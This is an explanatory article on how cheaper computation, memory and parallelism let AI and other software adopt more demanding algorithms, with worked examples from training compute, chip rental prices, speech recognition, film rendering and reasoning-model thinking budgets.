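# Faster hardware as an input to AI progress: how cheaper computation, memory and parallelism make more complex algorithms usable

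## What hardware contributes and how it is counted

In artificial intelligence (AI), hardware progress is an increase in the computation, memory or bandwidth that a dollar buys or a single chip provides. It is one of several inputs to AI progress, along with better algorithms, more data and more money. A developer with one chip who buys a second identical one doubles the available computing power by spending more, without any hardware progress.

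Hardware and algorithms can partly substitute for each other. In *Research topic*, an agenda for research on forecasting AI, AI Impacts observed that many tasks can be done either with poor software and a lot of hardware or with good software and less hardware. The group also asked whether advances in hardware encourage advances in software. If they do, progress cannot simply be divided into a hardware share and a software share.

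### Operations, memory and waiting time

The basic unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition or multiplication of numbers that may have fractional parts. The compute of a task, such as training a model, is the total number of operations it takes. A chip's speed is the number of operations it performs each second, written FLOP/s. Nvidia's H100, a chip released in 2022, performs at most about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks computing trends, estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, took roughly 5 × 10^26 FLOP. One H100 at full speed would take about 16,000 years to perform that many operations.

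Chips reach high speeds by doing many operations at once. Work is parallel when its parts do not need each other's results. For example, a thousand multipliers can do a thousand separate multiplications in the time of one. Work is serial when each step needs the result of the step before, as when a weather simulation has to compute Wednesday before Thursday. Adding arithmetic units to a chip speeds up parallel work but not serial work, which gets faster only if the individual steps do.

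Memory capacity, measured in bytes, limits the size of a model because the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) have to fit in memory. Memory bandwidth, measured in bytes per second, is the rate at which data move between memory and the arithmetic units. If bandwidth is too low, those units sit idle. Distance also matters, since a chip can read its own on-board memory orders of magnitude faster than it can fetch data from another board, according to *Transformative AI and Compute*.

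Training produces a model, and inference runs the finished model to answer requests. Both use the same stock of chips, as do the experiments researchers run between large training runs. Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cited one estimate that inference took 44% of OpenAI's compute.

Inference speed has two measures, and improving one can worsen the other. Latency is the wait for one result, and throughput is the number of results per second across all users. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. Handling many users' requests in one batch makes much better use of the chip, as Tom's Hardware explains, but each user may then wait longer for every token. Erdil (2025) models this trade-off mathematically in *Inference economics of language models*. For any given cost per token, Erdil searches over batch sizes and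 ways of dividing the work among chips to find the arrangement that writes fastest, within limits on arithmetic, memory bandwidth and the network. The result is a curve of speed against cost, so how fast given hardware runs a model depends on the cost per token.

Counting FLOP/s alone can therefore miss improvements. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* from November 2026 reports that the world's capacity for agentic inference (running models that carry out long tasks by themselves) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6-fold. Epoch AI's index of inference performance also includes memory and communication between chips. Most of the figures below are still in operations because the field measures training that way.

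### Loss, scaling laws and compute-equivalent gain

Researchers usually measure how much compute improves a language model by its pretraining loss, which is how badly the model predicts unseen text after its first training stage. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in eight has a loss of 3 bits, and if the probability rises to one in four, the loss falls to 2 bits.

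Loss falls with compute in a regular way, and researchers call the regularity a scaling law. A simple form is

L(C) = E + A × C^(−α)

where C is training compute, E is a floor set by the unpredictability of text itself, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to their results. Take α = 0.05 as an illustration. Ten times the compute then multiplies the gap above the floor by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, and so removes 11% of it. The next tenfold increase removes 11% of what remains. Steady improvement thus takes repeated multiplication of compute, which is why growth rates matter more here than absolute amounts.

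A model with a lower loss is not always a more useful product. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, a very large model from early 2025, disappointed many people. Josh You of Epoch AI told the publication Transformer that he believed OpenAI itself considered it worse at coding than a smaller model from Anthropic.

The scaling curve also lets us measure algorithmic improvements in terms of compute. Suppose a new training method reaches some loss with 10^24 FLOP, and the old method needs 3 × 10^24 FLOP to get there. The new method's compute-equivalent gain is the ratio of the two, which is 3. Switching to it lowers the loss as much as tripling the compute would with the old method. For some methods the ratio changes with scale, so a single number does not describe the gain at every scale.

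### An identity for training compute

The compute of a training run is the product of four things:

training compute = price-performance × money spent on hardware × running time × share of peak speed achieved

Price-performance is measured in operations per second per dollar, so multiplying it by dollars and seconds gives a number of operations. The last factor, the share of peak speed, is needed because chips never sustain their rated speed, as they lose time waiting for data, other chips and repairs. Of these factors, only price-performance counts as hardware progress itself, though better memory and networks can also raise the share of peak speed.

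Leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4, released in 2023, on about 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, Transformer reported. Epoch AI's price data imply that an A100 cost around $13,000 in 2025 dollars and gave 2.4 × 10^10 16-bit operations per second per dollar. The chips would then have cost about $325 million, excluding servers, networking and buildings. At full speed, they could together perform about 7.8 × 10^18 operations per second, or 6.4 × 10^25 FLOP over 95 days. Assuming, for illustration, that they averaged a third of their peak speed, the run took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

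If OpenAI used H100s instead, 25,000 of them would triple the compute, because each is about three times as fast as an A100. But an H100 cost $26,000 in 2025, twice as much as an A100, so the total cost would double. With the budget held at $325 million, OpenAI could buy only half as many chips and would get 1.6 times the compute. "Better chips" can therefore mean either the threefold gain in speed per chip or the 1.6-fold gain in speed per dollar.

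### Better chips and more chips

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), a dashboard last updated in November, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown 5× per year since 2020, with a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6×. It gives no separate figures for 2025 and 2026. AI chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49× per year since 2023. At that pace, better performance per dollar alone would take four years to increase training compute fivefold.

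Because the factors multiply, their shares of the growth are best compared using logarithms. The logarithm of 1.49 is about a quarter of the logarithm of 5, so price-performance accounts for roughly a quarter of the growth. More money, longer runs and better use of the chips account for the rest. The dashboard's figure for training costs, which have risen 3.5× per year, allows a rough check, because a run's cost reflects both the number of chips and how long they are in use. Multiplying 3.5 by 1.49 gives 5.2, close to the measured 5, though the trends cover different years.

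In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI split the growth since 2018 another way, by looking at the chips that developers of large models had actually used:

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of each chip | 1.41× | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |
| Number of chips | 1.69× | 1.50–1.91 | 41% |
| Length of the run | 1.53× | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |

The three rates multiply to about 3.6× per year, below the 4.2× that Epoch AI measured directly, because some models lack data for some factors. Utilisation, the share of peak speed achieved, may have added another 1.1× per year, but only 22 models had an estimate. Epoch AI labels its compute estimates as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30, depending on how much the developer disclosed. Errors of that size would make a comparison of two models unreliable, but they matter less for a trend in which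 compute has grown about ten-thousandfold.

By either method, then, better chips account for about a quarter. The agreement is partly luck, since speed per chip leaves out the chip's price. Nvidia's GB300, a recent model, is roughly 200 times as fast as the company's P100 from 2016 and costs about 5.5 times as much after inflation. Epoch AI calculates that it is 37 times as fast per dollar.

The 49% annual gain in price-performance was also uneven. Epoch AI divides the combined performance of all AI chips sold in a quarter by what buyers spent on them, so the figure changes when buyers switch to a new generation. It grew only 6% per year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300. Chips bought in 2025 gave 91% more performance per dollar than those bought in 2024. The series stops at the end of 2025 because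 sales estimates for later quarters are incomplete.

These are rated speeds from specification sheets, and the prices reflect market power as well as engineering. Google's TPU v6e has about two and a half times the rated speed per dollar of Nvidia's GB300. Part of the gap is because Epoch AI values Google's chips at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while the GB300's price includes Nvidia's large profit margin.

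Arithmetic precision also complicates the count. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that halving the number of bits in each number roughly doubles a chip's throughput, and that common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4. Chip designers had to build units for these shorter numbers, and AI developers had to find ways to train with them. The 49% figure leaves out most of this gain because it counts operations multiplied by their bit width, while a count in plain FLOP/s includes all of it as a hardware gain.

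In at least one clear case from 2026, computing power grew through both better chips and more of them. Epoch AI estimated that between the second and third quarters, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs rose about 65%, to some 800,000 chips, while their total computing power doubled. The average chip must therefore have become about 1.2 times as powerful, and most of the growth came from shipping more chips.

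Epoch AI attributes most of the growth in training compute since 2010 to higher spending rather than better hardware. According to its *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. This spending covers inference and experiments as well as training.

Spending and training time cannot keep growing at this rate indefinitely. Training runs longer than about nine months make poor economic sense, and Epoch AI expects frontier developers to reach that length around 2027. The leading laboratories have also been adding compute faster than the world's total has grown, which they can do only until they use most of that total. After that, Epoch AI argues, their growth would depend much more on how fast the industry makes chips. Their compute would then grow more slowly, and better chips would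 account for a larger share of the growth.

### The price of renting chips in 2026

Many developers rent their chips, and rents rose for most of 2026. The price of a one-year H100 contract had already risen from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to *The Great GPU Shortage* by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis. Before late 2025, most of the market had expected H100 rents to fall once the more efficient Blackwell chips arrived. The firm pointed to surging demand, especially from AI agents, and to a jump in memory prices that made new servers more expensive and delayed some of them. From January to October 2026, rents rose 35% for the H100, 120% for the newer B200 and 160% for the H200, according to figures from the investor Andreessen Horowitz cited in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*.

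The rise in rental prices paused in the autumn of 2026. An hour on a B300, a Blackwell chip, cost $4.55 in November 2025, $7.72 at the end of October 2026 and $7.19 in late November, according to an index quoted in The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand*. The article links the dip to new US export rules, which left Asian data centres with capacity they had meant for Chinese customers. SemiAnalysis also reported that B300 and GB300 contract prices fell by 10% in November. Large training runs need large blocks of chips with fast networking. Elon Musk replied to SemiAnalysis that prices had fallen for small blocks but were still rising for these large ones, according to International Business Times UK's *'Actually Online Right Now'*.

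Not every index shows the increase. The H100 series in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* stayed near $2.80 from November 2025 to March 2026. It blends contract prices with other market prices, and cloud companies tend to leave their on-demand prices unchanged for months even when they sell out. They had sold out by February, so the steady price did not mean that buyers could get H100s.

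A dollar spent renting B300s in late November 2026 bought about 37% less chip time than a year before, although the chips were no slower. Price-performance depends on scarcity as well as engineering, so in a shortage it can fall for renters even while chip designs improve.

### From hardware to better AI

Cheaper or faster computation can improve AI in four ways. Developers can train the same kind of model with more compute, moving it further down its scaling curve. They can also switch to an algorithm that needs more computation than older chips could have done in the same time. Some algorithms gain a larger advantage over older methods as compute grows, so better hardware makes them more worth using. Finally, researchers can run more experiments, which help them find new algorithms and decide which ones are worth a large training run.

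## Processor speed: more elaborate algorithms within the same waiting time

People will wait only so long for a result. This time budget and the speed of the machine together set how much work a program can do:

affordable operations = speed × time budget

If a phone keyboard has to suggest the next word within a tenth of a second, a chip that performs 10^9 operations per second allows it 10^8 operations per suggestion. On a chip ten times as fast, the same program would finish in a hundredth of a second, but hardly anyone would notice the difference. The designers can instead switch to a method that takes 10^9 operations and guesses the right word more often, still within a tenth of a second.

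The formula assumes that the program can use the chip's full speed, which slow memory and serial steps often prevent.

### How long people will wait

The classic estimates of tolerable delay come from Robert Miller, a behavioural scientist at IBM. Miller (1968), in *Response time in man-computer conversational transactions*, went through 17 kinds of request to a computer and suggested a limit for most of them. Some examples:

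| Request | Suggested limit |
|---|---|
| Show the character just typed | 0.1 to 0.2 seconds |
| Turn to the next page of a text | 1 second |
| Look up a listed fact, for a frequent user | 2 seconds |
| Answer a question that combines several records | 4 seconds |
| Run a short program an engineer has just written | 15 seconds |

Miller attributed this to short-term memory. Someone in the middle of a task is holding several things in mind and is more likely to forget them if a wait lasts more than about two seconds. People tolerate longer delays after finishing a step, such as finding a phone number, because they have less to remember. Miller also argued that efficiency drops suddenly at certain delays. Once users have turned to something else, a ten-second wait may be no better than a one-minute wait. Delays of 15 seconds or more rule out anything like a conversation with the machine.

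In 1993 the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen reduced the limits to three. A response within 0.1 seconds feels instantaneous, one within 1 second leaves the user's train of thought intact, and after about 10 seconds the user's attention moves elsewhere. Nielsen later explained on the site UX Tigers that the shortest limits stay fixed as computers change because the human brain stays the same.

The evidence for the exact numbers is weaker than their fame suggests. Miller called them best guesses and wanted tests with experienced users doing real work. Shneiderman (1984) reviewed the existing experiments and found that frequent users preferred responses of under a second for most tasks, and that productivity rose as delays fell. But errors increased when responses were either too fast or too slow. In a 2017 experiment with computer mice, described in the Web Performance Calendar, Forch and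 colleagues found that the shortest delay people noticed ranged from 34 to 137 milliseconds and averaged 65.

This argument only requires that limits on waiting time change much more slowly than hardware does. If the true limit is half of what a designer assumed, the more computationally demanding method becomes usable one doubling of processor speed later.

Deadlines create time budgets too. A forecast of tomorrow's weather has to be ready today, and a film studio has to finish every frame before the release date. These budgets may be hours or months, but the same formula applies.

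### Two methods and a one-second limit

Suppose a program has to process n items within one second and can use either of two methods that give the same result. Method A takes n² operations, for example because it compares every item with every other. Method B takes 1,000 × n × log2(n) operations. It avoids most of the comparisons, but each step takes far more work, hence the factor of 1,000.

On a machine that performs 10^6 operations per second, A can handle 1,000 items, because 1,000² is 10^6. For B, n × log2(n) can be at most 1,000, and this allows only about 140 items. On a machine a thousand times as fast, the order reverses:

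| Operations per second | Items A can handle | Items B can handle |
|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 1,000 | about 140 |
| 10^9 | about 31,600 | about 62,700 |

Both methods take about 1.9 × 10^8 operations to process about 13,700 items. A is the better choice on machines that run fewer than 1.9 × 10^8 operations per second, and B is better on faster ones.

Programmers may have known about B all along, but they had good reason not to use it on the slow machine, where it would have cut the number of items from 1,000 to 140. On the fast machine, switching from A to B doubles the number. At 10^10 operations per second, B would handle about 526,000 items and A only 100,000.

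B has the advantage on large problems because its running time grows more slowly with problem size. In many real cases, the slower method instead gives a better answer to the same problem, such as a more accurate transcript or a more realistic picture. Here too, designers cannot use the better method until it runs within the time available.

### What speed buys in a search

A program that plays a board game can look ahead by trying each possible move, then each possible reply, and so on. If every position allows b moves (the branching factor), looking d moves ahead means examining about b^d positions. A machine S times as fast can examine S × b^d positions in the same time. The number of extra levels it can search is therefore

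extra levels = log(S) / log(b)

A thousandfold speed-up lets a program search three levels deeper in the same time if each position has 10 moves, or two levels deeper if each has 30. Each further level requires multiplying the speed by the number of moves per position again, so even very large hardware gains deepen the search only a little.

With a better algorithm, the same speed-up adds more depth to the search. Alpha–beta pruning skips moves once the program can tell that they will not affect its choice. At its best, it reduces the effective branching factor to about the square root of b. In a game with 36 moves per position, the factor falls to 6, and a thousandfold speed-up adds 3.9 levels instead of 1.9.

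The same pruning method adds more search depth on a faster machine. At 10^6 positions per move, pruning deepens the search from 3.9 to 7.7 levels, and at 10^9 from 5.8 to 11.6.

### Keeping up with a speaker

Live speech recognition has an unusually strict time limit because the program must keep up with the speaker. A program that needs 1.2 seconds to process each second of speech is 12 seconds behind after a minute, and the delay keeps growing as long as the speaker continues. *Pushing the Limits of On-Device Streaming ASR* (2026) therefore calls it a critical requirement that the program process every chunk of audio in less time than the chunk lasts; otherwise, it starts to lose audio.

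Dragon Systems, a dictation software company, aimed to produce the best speech recognition that could run in real time on the desktop computers of the day, according to *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* by Xuedong Huang, James Baker and Raj Reddy. Baker led the 15-year development of the company's main product, Dragon NaturallySpeaking. He and his coauthors attribute Dragon's success to simplified algorithms that gave more accuracy for the computation they required, rather than to radically new ones. Each new generation of desktop computers let the company's software do more computation in real time.

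Many recognisers of that period had a built-in way to trade accuracy for time. Beam search, which Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon University introduced in a system called Harpy, keeps only the most promising partial transcripts at each moment. Keeping more of them lowers the risk of dropping the right one but takes more computation. On a faster computer, developers could keep more transcripts without inventing a new method.

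Designers can also fit a method to slow hardware. Varela Sánchez and Martín-Coello Juárez (2026), in *Oído*, ran a speech recogniser with 13 million parameters on a microcontroller, a small self-contained chip that costs about $5. Their first version took 1.97 seconds to process each second of audio, so it would have finished a ten-minute speech almost ten minutes late. A chip slightly more than twice as fast would have kept up with the speaker.

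The researchers kept the same chip and rebuilt the program. They made most of the network process sound in steps of 80 milliseconds instead of 40, shrank its first layers and stored many parameters in 4 bits instead of 8. They also had the chip fetch parameters while it was calculating. In streaming mode, where the program transcribes while the person is still talking, the time needed to process one second of audio fell from 1.77 seconds to 0.72 for the larger of two new models and 0.54 for the smaller. The larger model got 7.1% of words wrong on clear recordings of audiobooks.

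The same model's error rate was only 4.6% when it could process the whole recording first. Later words help to identify earlier ones, but a live program has to transcribe the earlier words before the later ones arrive. The *Qwen-Audio-3.0-ASR Technical Report* (2026) measured this loss of accuracy on an H100, which is far more powerful than a microcontroller. With a delay of 400 milliseconds, the system's word error rate in English was 13.38%, compared with 11.78% without streaming.

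A faster chip does not shorten the wait for the speaker's next words. *Pushing the Limits of On-Device Streaming ASR* puts the total delay at roughly

delay = wait for audio + length of chunk / processing speed

with the speed given as a multiple of real time. If a program waits 0.4 seconds for audio and then processes a 0.4-second chunk at five times real time, the total is 0.48 seconds. Doubling the chip's speed would reduce it to 0.44.

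Still, a faster processor can run a larger model that makes better use of the audio it has. *Voxtral Realtime* (2026) presents a model with 4 billion parameters, about 300 times as many as the one on the microcontroller. Its developers designed it for streaming from the start, and they report that it matches the quality of an offline system while keeping the delay under a second.

### Blinn's law in computer graphics

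Jim Blinn, a pioneer of computer graphics, observed that "as technology advances, rendering time remains constant." Rendering means calculating an image from a description of a scene. The textbook *Physically Based Rendering* explains Blinn's law by noting that a film needs a certain number of images by a certain date, which limits the computing time for each. When computers get faster, artists build more complex scenes and choose more demanding methods.

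James Kajiya published path tracing in 1986, long before computers were fast enough to make films with it. The method traces random paths of light through a scene and averages the results, which reproduces effects such as soft shadows and light bouncing off walls. A picture of two spheres, only 256 pixels on each side, took seven hours on an IBM computer that had cost roughly $280,000 when it first came out. A 90-minute film has about 130,000 frames, so at seven hours per frame, that computer would have needed more than a century to render the film, even if every frame were as small and simple as this picture.

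Film studios used a method that needed less computation, rasterisation, which draws the objects in a scene one after another and handles reflected light poorly. It also let them render scenes too large for their computers' memory. In 2001 Marcos Fajardo showed images from an early version of Arnold, a renderer based on random sampling. The images combined complex objects with realistic light, and each had taken only tens of minutes to render. Fajardo then took Arnold to Sony Pictures Imageworks, which developed it for film production. Similar methods are now common in film.

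The blog post *moores law and ray budget* (2006) estimated how many more rays of light per pixel a renderer could trace for the same money. Around 1979, Turner Whitted rendered a 640 by 480 pixel image by tracing about one ray per pixel. Computing power per dollar had since doubled about 18 times and the number of pixels on a screen about three times, so the same money could pay for 2^15, or about 33,000, rays per pixel. In path tracing, random noise is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so this increase would reduce it by a factor of about 180.

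Faster hardware and more efficient sampling both reduced the time per image, which helped bring path tracing within the same waiting time. Eric Veach's 1997 dissertation introduced sampling methods that greatly improved efficiency, and *Physically Based Rendering* describes gains like these as critical to the adoption of path tracing.

A method that needs more computation is not always more complicated. According to the chapter *pbrt over the Years* in *Physically Based Rendering*, the book's first two editions devoted many pages to techniques that saved time by reusing light calculations between nearby points. The book later dropped almost all of them because better sampling and much faster computers had made path tracing and its relatives the better choice. Path tracing also made artists' work easier, since they could control quality mainly by choosing the number of samples per pixel.

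Blinn's law is only approximate. An average frame of Pixar's *Toy Story* took two hours to render in 1995. Ten years later, a frame of *Cars* took 15 hours on average, even though the studio had about 300 times as much computing power. Pixar could spend longer on each frame because it had bought more computers and could render many frames at once. But a game running at 60 frames per second has to render each image in less than 17 milliseconds, and Jeff Atwood's blog post *Real-Time Raytracing* describes how graphics chips had to "cheat mightily" to manage it.

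People sometimes use faster processors to shorten the wait instead. *The Workflow Scale*, a 2011 essay on computer animation by Eric Enderton and Daniel Wexler, argues that a modest speed-up leads to more complex scenes rather than shorter waits, and that a new technology is much more likely to succeed if it shortens the wait enough to change how artists work, for example by letting them adjust a light and see the result at once. This fits Miller's claim that efficiency changes suddenly at certain delays.

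### Longer thinking in reasoning models

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out intermediate steps, its thinking, before it answers. The user waits while it does so, and the time budget limits the length:

thinking tokens = tokens per second × acceptable wait

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* announced a service that runs GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second. This is up to 14 times the model's standard speed, which implies a standard speed of roughly 54 tokens per second. Within Miller's limit of 15 seconds, the model can write about 800 tokens at standard speed and up to about 11,000 in Ultrafast mode.

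A model often gives a better answer when it thinks for longer. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) describes a simple way to test this with the model s1-32B. To shorten the thinking, the researchers insert the marker that ends it, which forces the model to answer. To lengthen it, they suppress that marker and add the word "Wait" so that the model continues. On difficult reasoning problems, the model's accuracy rose with the amount of thinking.

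When time is short, however, a model that answers directly can be better than one that reasons first. *EdgeReasoning* (2025) compared the two on small chips like those in robots and other devices. To answer in under 10 seconds, a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters had to stop after 128 tokens, which left its accuracy 34% lower than that of a direct model of the same size. The direct model was the better choice whenever the time limit was under 20 seconds.

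This is a real-world counterpart to methods A and B. The crossover time depends on how many tokens the reasoning model needs and how fast the chip generates them. If a new chip generated tokens ten times as fast for both models, the crossover would fall from about 20 seconds to about 2, and reasoning would become practical in a conversation without any change to either model.

Extra thinking eventually stops helping, at a point that depends on the task. In the *EdgeReasoning* tests, returns began to diminish after 300 to 400 tokens. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested questions that depend mainly on knowing facts, which a model can rarely work out by thinking longer if it does not already know them. Two Gemini 2.5 models from Google improved by more than 6% when their thinking budget rose from 256 to 1,024 tokens, largely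 because the smaller budget had cut off their reasoning. Doubling the larger budget brought no further improvement. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens at its higher settings, with almost no change in accuracy.

Too much thinking can even make answers worse. *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) forced models to write a minimum number of thinking tokens, and accuracy on three sets of math problems fell as the minimum rose. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may have different limits. But the results show that a faster chip improves answers only when the model can use the extra tokens well.

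Algorithms can also make better use of a given waiting time. For the user, halving the tokens a model needs has the same effect as doubling the speed of the chip. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Thought calibration*, trained small detectors to read a model's internal state and stop its thinking once it produced nothing new. This removed up to 60% of the thinking tokens without hurting performance on problems like those used in training, and up to 20% on other problems. *DLER* (2025) trained models to reason more briefly. These models could write several answers to a problem in the same time, and they reached higher accuracy than models that reasoned at length.

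#### Faster chips and faster services

In 2026, several suppliers sold chips or services that generate tokens much faster than usual. In March, Nvidia announced the Groq 3 chip for running language models, with a target of up to 1,500 tokens per second. Techzine's *Nvidia's Groq 3 LPU targets agentic AI inference at GTC 2026* (2026) notes that 100 tokens per second seems fast to a human reader but would be very slow for AI agents that constantly communicate with each other. People read only a few words per second, so they too benefit from higher speeds mostly when the model generates text they don't read, such as its thinking.

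In August, the testing firm Artificial Analysis measured a rack of Groq 3 chips at 3,431 tokens per second on Google's Gemma 4 31B model, about four times as fast as the next-fastest public service, at 870. The comparison was uneven because, according to Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), the Groq rack answered one request at a time on a private connection, while the other services were sharing their hardware among many customers. Gemma 4 31B is also small enough to fit into a single rack, unlike the largest models.

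Generating tokens faster does not speed up a whole task by the same factor. Cerebras, which makes the chips that Ultrafast mode runs on, tested the model on GDPval, a set of professional tasks, and reported that the work went 5.6 times as fast from start to finish (Er, 2026, *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast with OpenAI*). If tokens had come 14 times as fast throughout, about 12% of the original time would have gone on things other than generating tokens, such as running tools.

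Some of the speed also comes from better software. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model has an Ultrafast mode that generates tokens up to eight times as fast as its standard mode. The mode runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, but Harris (2026), in *How NVIDIA GPUs Help Accelerate OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast*, also credits continuous improvements to the inference software. OpenAI's head of inference says there that Astra itself can write fast code for Nvidia's chips.

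With OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers*, developers can pay more to run GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 2.5 times the usual speed. Two customers using the same chips can therefore get different numbers of tokens within the same waiting time, depending on what they pay. Erdil modelled this trade-off between speed and cost.

#### Spending the gain on a shorter wait

The software company GitLab describes limits like Miller's among programmers who use AI agents. Programmers stay with a task if the agent finishes within a few minutes, but otherwise they move on to something else and later have to reread the request and review changes that may be half an hour old. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Er used to wait a couple of minutes for a task that Ultrafast mode now finishes before there is time to switch to something else.

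In GitLab's tests, GPT-6 Astra finished a typical coding task in 43% less time than GPT-5.6 Sol and used 43% fewer tokens, but it solved only 63.3% of the tasks, against 76.7% for Sol. Astra seems to have saved time mainly by writing less, since time and tokens fell by the same proportion. If so, a service about 1.8 times as fast would let Sol finish in the same time as Astra while keeping Sol's higher success rate. The two models differ in other ways, though, so we cannot attribute the whole gap in success to the number of tokens.

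Over the longer term, progress did speed up when reasoning models arrived. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared trends on four measures of AI ability. On three, reasoning models brought a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. The fourth, a set of programming problems that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. Developers began using more computation for each answer at about the same time as they expanded reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, so we cannot tell from the trends how much of the acceleration came from longer thinking, let alone from faster chips.

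### Wirth's law

Faster hardware does not necessarily produce better results. In *A Plea for Lean Software* (1995), Niklaus Wirth, a Swiss computer scientist who had designed several programming languages, argued that much of the gain had gone into bulkier programs that did the same jobs. The essay quotes a rule that people now call Wirth's law, though Wirth credited it to a colleague, Martin Reiser: "Software is getting slower more rapidly than hardware becomes faster."

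Wirth's main example was the text editor. Around 1970, programmers could write one that needed only 8,000 bytes of memory. By 1995, editors needed a hundred times as much, yet still mainly inserted, deleted and moved text. Between 1978 and 1993, Intel's main line of processors became 335 times as powerful. Wirth wrote that modern software would have been unusable without such gains. He blamed companies for adding almost any feature that customers asked for, and for rushing products to market instead of simplifying them.

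To show that the bulk was unnecessary, Wirth and Jürg Gutknecht built an operating system called Oberon in three years. Its core took up less than 200,000 bytes, including a text editor and a compiler, which translates code into machine instructions.

We can add Wirth's objection to the formula for the time budget:

useful operations = speed × time budget / overhead

Overhead here is the number of operations the computer performs for each one the method needs. If a processor becomes 335 times as fast while overhead grows a hundredfold, it can perform only 3.35 times as many of the needed operations in the same time. If overhead grows faster than speed, that number falls.

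Later measurements partly support Wirth. The programmer Dan Luu (2017) timed how long computers take to show a typed character. Machines from the 1970s and 1980s commonly took 30 to 50 milliseconds, while modern ones often took 100 to 200. Luu's figures include exceptions. In the selection reprinted by the research group Ink & Switch, an Apple IIe took 30 milliseconds, but a Symbolics workstation from the 1980s took 300. The modern range matches Miller's limit for typing almost exactly, possibly because developers have little reason to remove a delay until users complain about it.

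Wirth accepted that harder problems need more complex programs and objected only to complexity that serves no purpose. But people disagree about which features are worthwhile. Wirth considered overlapping windows unnecessary, for example, while few users today would give them up.

AI developers have a stronger incentive to avoid waste, because computation is one of their largest costs. Even so, o4-mini's eightfold increase in thinking on factual questions is close to what Wirth described, because it uses more computing time and makes users wait longer but hardly improves the answers.

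### Why a constant response time hides the hardware

When designers use every gain in processor speed to run better algorithms, response time stays the same and the hardware's contribution is hard to see. A history of dictation software, for example, would list a series of better algorithms that all ran in real time, so the effect of the faster computers that made them possible would not appear in the response times.

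Publication dates can also mislead about when progress happened. Path tracing was published in 1986, but film studios could not use it on a large scale until computers were far faster, so it changed the look of films only about two decades later.

Response time can also stay constant without any progress. The user waits equally long whether the extra operations improve the picture, as under Blinn's law, or are wasted, as under Wirth's law. To distinguish the two cases, we have to measure the quality of the results as well as the time.

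Running the new program on the old machine shows how much the hardware contributes. In the example with two methods, method B processes 62,700 items in one second on the new machine, but would need about 17 minutes on the old one. Method A would need about 4 seconds for the same job on the new machine and about 66 minutes on the old one. B is thus about four times as fast as A on either machine, but on the old one both missed the one-second limit by so much that nobody would have tried either of them on a job of that size.

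## Memory: what fits and how fast it can be read

Memory capacity determines which models and methods can run on a machine at all, while bandwidth often determines how fast they run.

AI chips keep most of their data in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory dies next to the processor. Nvidia's B200 has 180 GB of HBM and can read it at about 8 TB per second. The processor also contains a small amount of much faster memory, and the server has a larger amount of slower, cheaper host memory.

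### Storing results instead of recalculating them

Memory can replace computation. If a program needs a million sines, it can first calculate the sines of 3,600 angles, one for every tenth of a degree, and then look up the nearest angle each time. This takes 3,600 sine calculations instead of a million, but it uses some memory and loses a little accuracy.

In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) built a similar table into a language model. An ordinary model uses several of its early layers to recognize that a familiar run of tokens, such as a famous person's name, belongs together. The researchers' module, Engram, uses the last few tokens as a key and fetches a learned list of numbers for that combination in one step.

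The experiment kept the total number of parameters and the computation per token fixed while moving parameters from the rest of the network into the table. Loss was lowest when the table held 20 to 25% of the parameters that are not used for any given token. It fell only slightly, from 1.725 to 1.711 in the larger test, but with no extra computation. Loss rose again when the table's share was much larger, because a table cannot do reasoning that depends on context.

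In another test, they kept the network fixed and enlarged the table from about 258,000 entries to 10 million. Loss kept falling along a power law. The keys depend only on the text, so the server can fetch entries before the model needs them. A table of 100 billion parameters in host memory slowed the model by less than 3%. The Chinese company DeepSeek has since used the method in a large model. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes tables with 196 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, they would not fit in a B200's HBM.

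When memory is scarce, developers can reduce how much they use by doing more computation. Training normally stores intermediate results from every layer, which are used later to calculate how to adjust the parameters. According to Gholami, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Memory Wall*, storing only some of these results and recalculating the rest can cut the memory used for them by a factor of five, while adding 20% more computation.

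### Fitting the model

A model's weights, which make up nearly all of its parameters, need

weight memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at 2 bytes each, takes up 140 GB of memory. It fits on one B200, but not on one H100, which has 80 GB. Developers can split a model among several chips, but the chips then have to exchange results over slower connections.

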